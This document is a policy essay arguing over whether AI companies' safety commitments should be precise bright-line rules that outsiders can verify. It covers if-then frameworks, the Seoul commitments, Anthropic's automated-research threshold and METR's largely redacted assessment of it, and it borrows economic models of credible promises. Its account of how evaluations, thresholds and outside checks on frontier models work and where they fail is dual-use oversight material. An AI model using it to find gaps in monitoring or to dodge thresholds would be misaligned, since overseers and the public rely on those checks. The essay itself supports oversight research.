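# Can Outsiders Check It? Verifiability as an Argument for Precise AI Safety Commitments

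## Safety commitments, rules and standards, and the argument in outline

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical infrastructure, or automate AI research at the level of a human expert. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, at first voluntarily. The commitments in them vary in precision, with some naming a test and a score and others leaving the company to decide later whether a risk is "acceptable".

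People who prefer precise commitments often argue that journalists, raters, regulators and employees can tell whether a company has kept one, which gives the company a reason to keep it and everyone else a reason to believe it. Any step in this argument could fail while the others hold.

### The if-then form

Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, a form that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Each commitment sets a capability threshold, which is something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous without further protection. It then lists the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses that threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must delay the model's release or stop developing it until they are. This last promise is called a pause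 commitment.

In Karnofsky's worked example, a model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model crosses this threshold, the company may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The company may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

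Nobody can test for that threshold directly, because the decisive experiment would require novices to build and release a real weapon. Companies instead use easier tests, such as biology exam questions, and reason that a model that fails the easy test could not manage the hard task. They can also set the trigger below the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods. The policy aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would reach the trigger before it became dangerous.

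An invented company shows how much turns on the wording. Suppose it writes its commitment on biological weapons like this:

> If a model correctly answers more than 60 of the 100 questions in our laboratory test, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to get weapons advice from it.

Or suppose it writes this:

> If a model could give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, we will put appropriate safeguards in place before release, and we will delay the release if the remaining risk is not acceptable.

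Both versions have a threshold, a safeguard and a consequence. The first is a rule. The company has fixed its content in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. It is also a bright-line threshold because its trigger is sharp. The trigger here is a test score, but it could also be a date or a defined capability. The second is a standard, which names an aim and leaves its application to later judgement.

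If a model scores 58, the rule lets the company release it at once, even if the company's own biologists have watched it solve problems that the test leaves out. If another model scores 63 because the questions had leaked into its training data, the rule holds it back needlessly. Both are ordinary problems in testing. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that models may have memorised similar tasks, and that a model which looks weak may do better with different prompts or tools. Under the standard, the company could weigh all of this and get both cases right. But it could also talk itself into a release that it wanted for commercial reasons, and outsiders reading the announcement couldn't tell which had happened.

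### From the first framework to the Seoul commitments

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The first framework, Anthropic's, took effect on 19 September that year. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models advanced beyond its safety measures.

A week later, METR set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asked companies to cover five things: the limits beyond which a model would be unsafe, the protections in force, the evaluation procedure, the response if a model passed the limits, and accountability. Under accountability, it wanted companies to explain how "key stakeholders can verify that this is happening (or notice if it isn't)". Anthropic likewise promised procedural measures to ensure "verifiable compliance". Outside checking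 was therefore part of the idea from the start, although METR listed it as one of five components and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in any case.

If-then commitments spread through diplomacy. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of promises, published on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). ("Frontier" AI means general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones.) The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The document archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it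 would keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Each also promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France.

The text closes by saying that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify who should be able to make that assessment. They promised public transparency about how they carried out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases they would share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

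The promise to publish a framework is a small test of precision. It had a deadline and a visible product, so anyone could see who had kept it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Long after the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the original sixteen signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) as having none. The promise was less precise about what counted as a framework. The Seoul text requires one "focused on severe risks", and it takes some judgement to decide whether IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices qualifies.

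Frameworks have since moved partly into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act agree to define "measurable" risk tiers, but the test for going ahead with a model is whether its risks are "acceptable". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks remains limited, in part because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

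### Rules and standards

The published frameworks contain both kinds of wording. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and has a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark. Google DeepMind will deploy a model that has reached a dangerous capability level once evidence suggests that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the understanding of these risks is at an early stage. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. All of these passages appear in METR's collection.

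A single document can mix rules and standards. In its first framework, Anthropic defined one dangerous capability, early signs of self-replication, as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. It defined another, help with catastrophic misuse, as access that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate harm.

A precise commitment can still be lenient. xAI's second criterion is about as precise as a criterion can be, but a model with a dishonesty rate of 49 percent would satisfy it.

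A number also does not always measure what matters. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several types of threshold. On its account, thresholds that are easier to measure tend to be less closely connected to harm. A company can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but this is a poor guide to danger, since better methods allow smaller models to do more. A limit on risk itself, expressed as the probability and size of a harm, comes closest to what people care about, but aviation regulators set such limits using long records of failures, which nobody has for frontier AI. Capability thresholds lie in between, and most frameworks use them.

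The choice between rules and standards is much older than AI, and the usual account of it is economic. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the difference as one of timing, because lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. A lawmaker writing a rule works out what conduct is best once, at the start, whereas under a standard everyone who wants to comply must do some of that work, and a judge must do it again when deciding a case. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to apply, and it is worth the extra work when the same situation recurs often.

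A rule takes less total work than a standard when *n* × *s* > *F*, where *F* is the extra work of writing the rule, *s* is the work saved each time somebody applies it, and *n* is the number of applications. If the rule takes 100 more days to draft and saves five days per case, it saves work overall from the twenty-first case onward. A speed limit easily meets this condition because millions of drivers use it every day.

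Kaplow added that rules may also guide behaviour better, because people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. He also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. Rules' reputation for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct comes partly from their simplicity. The invented company could add a second test, or an exception for leaked questions, and still have a rule.

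For frontier AI, the economic account gives rules rather weak support at present. A company releases only a few frontier models a year, each unlike the last, and tests go out of date quickly, so the work of drafting a rule is spread over few cases. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible view in *From Principles to Rules*. They compared specific rules with high-level principles, which correspond to standards, and stressed that the two are ends of a spectrum. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they adapt less well than principles and encourage box-ticking. They advised governments to begin mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and to move towards rules as knowledge accumulates. One of their assumptions was that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed requirements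 for it.

Kaplow's account does not depend on outside checks. The managers of a company that everyone trusted and nobody watched would still have to choose between setting a threshold once and arguing the matter afresh for every model, and the comparison of costs would not change. The account treats the judge as a cost and does not consider whether the public believes the company. Verifiability is therefore a separate argument for rules. If it succeeds, it could justify a rule even where too few cases arise to recover the cost of drafting it.

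### The argument in numbered premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A promise is credible only if breaking it would probably be noticed and punished.
2. Outsiders can notice a breach only if the wording is precise.
3. The credibility gained is worth more than the evidence a precise threshold ignores.

Therefore, safety commitments should be bright-line rules.

"Outsiders" here means anyone who checks a commitment without controlling the decision, including ordinary employees as well as journalists, raters, regulators and auditors. Punishment includes fines, lost customers, resignations and bad press.

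The first two premises give only necessary conditions for credibility. If both are true, and if outsiders must be the ones to notice a broken promise, then a vague promise is not credible. It does not follow that a precise promise is credible, since a company could break it in secret, or in public without consequences. Anyone who relies on premise 3 is therefore also assuming that precise wording adds some credibility.

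Disputed breaches are evidence on premise 1 because they can show who noticed and what the company suffered. Promises that nobody could check are also evidence, because if companies kept them anyway, out of conviction or for fear of losing staff, the premise is too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly across measures. It would help to know whether they did better on the measures that outsiders could easily check.

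Any case in which outsiders caught a company breaking a vaguely worded promise would weaken premise 2. Evidence that raters who read the same vague commitment disagree about whether the company has met it would strengthen the premise. Cases in which outsiders missed the breach of a precise promise do not bear on the premise, because they concern access to the facts, which precise wording alone does not provide.

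Premise 3 is a comparison, so it needs evidence on both sides. Evidence on credibility would show whether regulators, rivals or employees act differently because they believe a precise promise. Evidence on the other side would include the errors that thresholds produce and the reasons companies give when they revise them, as Anthropic did in 2026. In the invented case, it would help to know how often a model that scores 58 is dangerous, how often one that scores 63 is harmless, and how much of what the company's biologists have seen is private evidence that no outsider could confirm.

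## Precise, observable and verifiable are three different things

Premise 2, that outsiders can notice a breach only if the promise is worded precisely, is about wording. Precise wording lets outsiders know exactly what to look for, but they still have to be able to look, and then convince someone who can act on what they find.

A commitment is precise to the extent that its text alone settles which facts would count as a breach. Whether a breach is observable depends on who is looking, because an engineer may be able to find out facts that a journalist cannot. A breach is verifiable if whoever has found it can show it to a third party with some power to respond, such as a court, a regulator or the public.

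The invented company's rule holds back any model that scores above 60 until outsiders have attacked it. Suppose a model scores 63 and the company releases it without waiting for those attacks. The rule is precise, but if the company keeps its scores private, nobody outside can observe the breach. An engineer who saw the score on a colleague's screen has observed it, but cannot verify it to anyone else if the engineer has no copy and the colleague denies everything.

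A breach can also be verifiable when the wording is vague and the public sees nothing. If the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards" and then released a model with none, a judge reading sealed documents could find a breach without defining "appropriate". Courts regularly make such findings under standards like reasonable care. A fact that everyone can observe may also fail to settle whether there was a breach, because people can all see a chatbot give a dangerous answer and still disagree about whether the risk was "acceptable".

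### What the parties know and what a court can establish

Economists separated observing from verifying in the 1980s to explain why business contracts leave so much out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) considered firms that cannot write every contingency into a contract. They argued that whoever owns the asset decides what happens in the cases the contract omits.

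In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) considered a buyer and a seller who both learn, after signing, what the goods are worth and what they cost to make. A court can learn neither. It can establish whether the goods changed hands and what the buyer paid, but if the deal falls through it cannot tell which side was to blame. A clause that lowers the price when the goods turn out to be worth little is then useless, even though both sides know what they are worth, because the seller will deny that the value is low and the court cannot check.

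Safety frameworks differ from these contracts in ways that mostly make enforcement harder. In the economists' models, the parties know the facts and only the judge doesn't, but a company makes its safety promises to the public, which usually doesn't know the facts either. Voluntary promises also seldom reach a judge. The third party is more often a customer or a newspaper reader, who may accept weaker proof than a court would but cannot order anyone to hand over documents. Grossman and Hart's point about ownership also applies directly. When a framework doesn't cover a situation, or nobody can enforce it, the company decides because it controls the model.

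Brundage and colleagues (2020) applied similar ideas to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This definition is looser than a court's, since a claim can be more or less verifiable. It still requires some precision, because a statement has to be fairly definite before anyone can falsify it. But most of their proposals concern evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of incidents, and hardware that lets others measure how much computing power a developer has used. A company could adopt all of these without changing the wording of its commitments.

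### Real clauses in a two-by-two table

Commitments fall into four kinds, depending on whether their wording is precise or vague and whether the relevant facts are observable or hidden. "Hidden" here means that an observer cannot learn the facts from published material.

| | Facts in public view | Facts hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise wording** | Publish a safety framework before the next summit; publish a risk report every three to six months | Run dangerous-capability tests every three months; keep a sixfold safety buffer |
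| **Vague wording** | Publish a framework "focused on severe risks"; set public goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" | Act when a risk becomes "severe"; act when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

Anyone can check whether the clauses at the top left were met on time. These include the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a framework and Anthropic's commitment to issue regular risk reports. The clauses at the top right look just as firm. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its 2023 policy ran out. The policy's precise wording made even this trivial lapse unmistakable, but the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

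In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict any buffer. The company had set an exact number for a quantity that neither it nor anyone else could measure.

Outsiders have the information they need to judge the clauses at the bottom left, but they may not agree on the answer. Anthropic publishes its safety goals, for example, so anybody can read them, but two careful readers may well disagree about whether they are ambitious. For a trigger that depends on "severe" risk, at the bottom right, outsiders have neither a definition of "severe" nor the test results.

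Meta's clause is harder to place. Its first framework, of February 2025, set the highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model enables something uniquely only if no other available tool would do, so whether it meets the threshold depends on rivals' models as well as Meta's. Outsiders can test the models that rivals have released, but neither they nor Meta can test the ones kept back. A model could even drop below the threshold without any change to it, because a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. Deciding what counts as "enabling" also takes judgement, so the clause belongs at the bottom right, though it is much more definite than "severe".

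The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) pushes companies towards the top row. For each of the main risks it covers, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control over AI, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The code does not specify who must do the measuring, so a tier that only the company's own staff can test for would satisfy it. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The same clause can therefore belong in the right-hand column for a journalist and the left-hand column for the regulator.

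### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The most instructive case at the top right is a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that if AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, other dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

In the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic described this threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The wording included a number and a reference period, but within six weeks Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate at which models' capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the rate of capability improvement.

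A rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how far apart the two readings are. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps up to three times as fast. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or between four and nine times. A company whose researchers had become exactly twice as productive would therefore have crossed the threshold if it refers to researchers' productivity, but would be well short of it if it refers to overall progress.

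The phrase about 2018 to 2024 has since gone. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The acceleration has to satisfy several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall capabilities.
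- The doubling must hold against the rate that the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

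Doubling here applies to the rate of growth. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

This is more careful than the February text, but only the doubling is exact. "Significant", "plausible", "substantial" and "likely" all call for judgement. The first baseline, how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, is also a counterfactual that nobody inside or outside the company can observe. Because the trigger is Anthropic's own determination, an outsider who proved that progress had doubled would not yet have shown a breach. Anthropic conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

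### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this threshold. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

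Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study, from August to October, in which METR staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

The main measurement compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. METR divided the rate of increase since October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated a ratio of 1.9, meaning that scores rose almost twice as fast in the later period. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.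 When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

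The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 runs from well below the threshold of 2 to well above it. Even with far better access than any journalist will get, METR could not say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. A more precise definition would not have helped much, because the problem was in the measurement.

People who had only public data were less able to judge whether progress had sped up. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable, but Anthropic could decide whether to disclose them.

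### What Anthropic redacted, and a figure of 1.97

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Cotra noted that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were also missing. METR was free to publish its headline conclusions, which have some value to the public because METR has a reputation to protect. But readers have to trust METR's judgement where they might otherwise have checked it.

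Anthropic's August risk report shows some of the detail that a public version can lose. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of 2, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

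A company can truthfully describe a value of 1.97 as "less than 2". A sharp threshold invites this kind of description, because readers only want to know which side of the line the company is on, and the company can tell them without revealing how close it is. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it, according to the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

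### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus filed with the US securities regulator ahead of its sale of shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the declaration was about the company's future pace.

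Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, had read the public report differently. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, based on progress METR had observed, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. So within a week, informed people using the same definition disagreed about whether the doubling had happened or was still to come.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because a trigger that waited for observed results would tend to go off late. By the time faster progress shows up in a benchmark trend, the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to examine than a test score. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected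 or when, and it had kept forecasts for future models, among other things, out of METR's report. Outsiders may eventually learn whether the forecast came true, but this would not tell them whether Anthropic should have made it earlier.

US law allows investors to sue over materially misleading statements in a prospectus of this kind, and a judge in such a case could order the company to produce its forecasts. The basis for the determination might therefore be verifiable in court even though it is hidden from the public. This possibility comes from securities law, and tighter wording in the safety policy would not change it.

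In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic conceded that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It proposed to publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would make some facts public, but the company would still be producing them. Bot Mutiny reported that during METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned outside check on a related matter, how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety.

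### Whether the test measures the danger

Even a test with published results can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) examined Anthropic's first policy with tools from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly. A court, for example, cannot measure how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so it uses stand-ins such as criminal history. Companies cannot observe catastrophic risk from AI directly either, so they estimate it from test scores and attempts to make the model misbehave.

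Such a measure is valid if it tracks what people care about, and reliable if different evaluators would get the same result. A precise rule makes a measure much more reliable. If two laboratories give a model the same 100 questions under the same conditions, they should report nearly the same score. But precision alone does not make the measure more valid, because the questions may have little to do with building a weapon.

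Kasirzadeh gave several reasons to doubt the validity of the early tests. A company tests its models one at a time, but several models that are each below a threshold might be dangerous in combination. The people trying to provoke bad behaviour may be less inventive than a real attacker, and no team can try every input. In its first policy, Anthropic defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without justifying those figures. Kasirzadeh worried that companies could exploit such numbers, for instance by arguing for a higher death threshold so that their system fell into a lower risk class.

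The capability index has the same weakness. It covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR regards its link to broader real-world ability as uncertain. Many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, so they distinguish less well between strong models. If Anthropic published every score on the index, outsiders could verify the ratio of 1.9 but still not know whether AI research had become twice as fast in the sense that makes it dangerous.

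Premise 2 therefore needs amending. It is slightly too strong because outsiders can catch a gross breach of a vague promise when the facts are public, as with the company that promised appropriate safeguards and had none. In less extreme cases, precision helps only people who have access to the facts. METR could object to "less than a factor of 2" because the policy contained a definite number and METR had seen the private figures to compare with it. Readers of the public report had the same number but nothing to compare it with. Anthropic clarified the wording of the threshold in April and again in July, but neither revision gave those readers any new facts to check it against.

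## Why a promise that can be checked is easier to believe

Companies make safety promises long before they have to act on them, and their interests can change in the meantime. According to premise 1, a promise is credible only if outsiders would probably notice and punish a breach. The reasoning behind this premise comes mostly from economists, who developed it for promises about floods, inflation and government debt.

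### A sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government's best course will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees. The government may have been sincere when it made the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce differs from the best plan to carry out once other people have made their choices.

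Their main example was inflation. Workers and firms settle wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, unemployment falls for a while, so a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to surprise people with higher inflation. *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001) presents a later model that makes this temptation easy to calculate. The government's loss is half the sum of unemployment squared and inflation squared. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent when inflation matches expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point.

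| | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero inflation and get it | 0% | 4% | 8 |
| People expect zero and the government surprises them | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| People foresee the temptation | 4% | 4% | 16 |

The government does best if people trust it to keep prices stable and it then surprises them with inflation. People can work this out, so they raise wages by 4 percent. Keeping prices stable would then push unemployment to 8 percent, so the government delivers the inflation people expected. It chose sensibly at every step, but its loss is twice what it would have been if it could have bound itself to zero inflation. Kydland and Prescott point out that discretion causes this trouble even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil".

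A pause commitment has the same structure. The company gets much of the benefit early, when a researcher joins, a legislator decides regulation can wait, or a rival holds back. It has to make the sacrifice later, when it has paid to train a model and a competitor is about to release one. The parallel is imperfect, because Kydland and Prescott's government breaks its word for the public's benefit, while a company may do so for its own.

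### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose the invented company's new model scores 63 on the laboratory test. Under the company's rule, an outside team must now spend 200 hours attacking the model before release. Let *b* be what the company would gain by skipping this step, say $10 million in earlier sales. If outsiders condemn the company for breaking its promise, it loses *L*, say $40 million, as customers and staff leave. They condemn it with probability *p* if it broke the promise and with probability *q* if it kept the promise. Because outsiders make mistakes, *q* is above zero.

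If the company breaks the promise, it can expect *b* − *pL*. If it keeps the promise, it can expect −*qL*. Keeping it is at least as good when −*qL* ≥ *b* − *pL*, which rearranges to:

(*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ *b*

Suppose the company promised only "appropriate safeguards", and that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4. The left side is then 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is less than 10, so the company breaks its promise. If the precise wording leaves *p* at 0.5 but lowers *q* to 0.05, the left side is 0.45 × 40 = 18, which is more than 10, so the company keeps its promise.

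The whole improvement from the precise wording comes from fewer false accusations, since outsiders are no better at catching a breach. A company that promised 200 hours of attacks can produce the outside team's records, but one that promised appropriate safeguards has no decisive answer to a critic who thinks them inappropriate. With the vague wording, the honest company expects to lose $16 million through undeserved blame, while a company that breaks its promise expects to lose only $10 million after subtracting what it gains from the breach.

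Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for clearer wording. To make the vague promise worth keeping, the penalty *L* would have to reach $100 million. An honest company would then expect to lose $40 million from being wrongly condemned, so it might well prefer to promise nothing. With the precise wording, an *L* of about $22 million is enough, and the honest company's expected loss is about $1 million.

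Outsiders can use the same condition to decide how much to believe a promise. They seldom know *b*, but with *L* at $40 million, the vague promise holds only if *b* is at most $4 million, while the precise one holds up to $18 million. If they thought *b* was equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $40 million, they would give the vague promise a 10 percent chance of holding and the precise one 45 percent, making the precise promise much more credible but still more likely to fail than to hold.

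These probabilities are invented, and precise wording does not guarantee them. If the company keeps its test scores private, *p* might be 0.1 and *q* 0.05. The left side would then be only 2, lower than under the vague promise.

### Agreeing that a line was crossed

The loss *L* is the sum of many people's reactions, so a single customer or employee who leaves may make little difference. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, modelled this problem with one seller, two buyers who pay in advance, and no court that can enforce a penalty. Suppose the price is 100 and an honest delivery costs the seller 55. The seller saves 55 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses 45 in profit, so cheating is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable if both buyers stay away, because the seller then loses 90.

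The second buyer has to give up a purchase because the seller cheated someone else. In the model, this buyer joins the boycott because staying out would signal that the arrangement no longer suits them. The arrangement would then collapse, and the seller could cheat them next. But the two buyers have different needs, and neither can predict how the other would judge a particular delivery. They can act together only if they share a way of classifying deliveries as wrongful or not, and know that they share it.

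Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that citizens have to coordinate to defend their rights against officials, and that limits on officials last only if it is in the officials' own interest to respect them. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), noted that even enemies at war tend to settle on limits that stand out. Both sides can recognise a ban on all poison gas without discussing it, whereas a limit that allowed some gas would leave each side guessing what the other would tolerate.

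A bright-line threshold could help outside observers in the same way. If they can see that a model scored 63 against a limit of 60, each of them knows that the company broke its promise and that the others can see it too. If the company promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, an employee who thinks it broke that promise can't be sure that others agree, and may not want to be the only one to resign.

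Precise wording is only one way to get this agreement. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, rules can be complex and ambiguous as long as a recognised process produces a single answer. They suggest that this is why established legal systems usually have one supreme court. A respected evaluator could likewise announce whether a company had met a vague standard, and outsiders could act on its verdict. The evaluator would have to be neutral, which rules out letting a company decide for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic does for automated research.

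Without such an authority, ambiguity causes worse problems than occasional disagreement. When one buyer fails to join a boycott, the other cannot tell whether that buyer judged the case differently or has given up on boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast conjectured that cooperation could survive some ambiguity, but they proved only that clear and unique classifications are enough to sustain it.

### Evidence from government borrowing

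Forty-nine of the fifty US states have some legal requirement to balance their budgets. Most of these laws date from the 1840s, when states adopted them to win back investors after nine states had defaulted. Courts almost never enforce them. In *Law, Focal Points and Fiscal Discipline*, Kelemen and Teo (2013) argued that bond investors enforce them instead. Investors care whether a state can repay its debts and whether other investors will keep lending to it, since a state can fall into crisis just by losing its lenders. A clear rule helps each investor predict when the others are likely to stop lending.

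They tested this on 521 observations of state credit ratings from the 1990s. Among states with strict rules, the predicted chance of having the best rating rose from about 20 percent where the rules were least clear to 75 percent where they were clearest. Among states with lax rules, it rose only from 24 percent to just under 36, and the coefficients reported for the combined ratings imply a fall. Where rules were unclear, stricter rules were associated with worse ratings.

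This is weaker evidence for precise wording than it looks. Kelemen and Teo's clarity index counts features of a state's budget process, such as whether the state follows standard accounting principles, puts all spending in a single bill and publishes performance measures. It does not measure how precisely the state worded its balanced-budget rule. The features it counts make a state's finances easier to see, so the result is stronger evidence for observability than for precision. States with good accounts may also be better run in other ways.

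Kelemen and Teo also cited California, which failed to pass a balanced budget in 2009 and had to pay some creditors in IOUs. Rating agencies sharply downgraded the state, and the gap between its borrowing costs and those of top-rated borrowers reached a record 1.72 percentage points. But investors would have reacted to a state that had run out of cash even if it had no balanced-budget rule.

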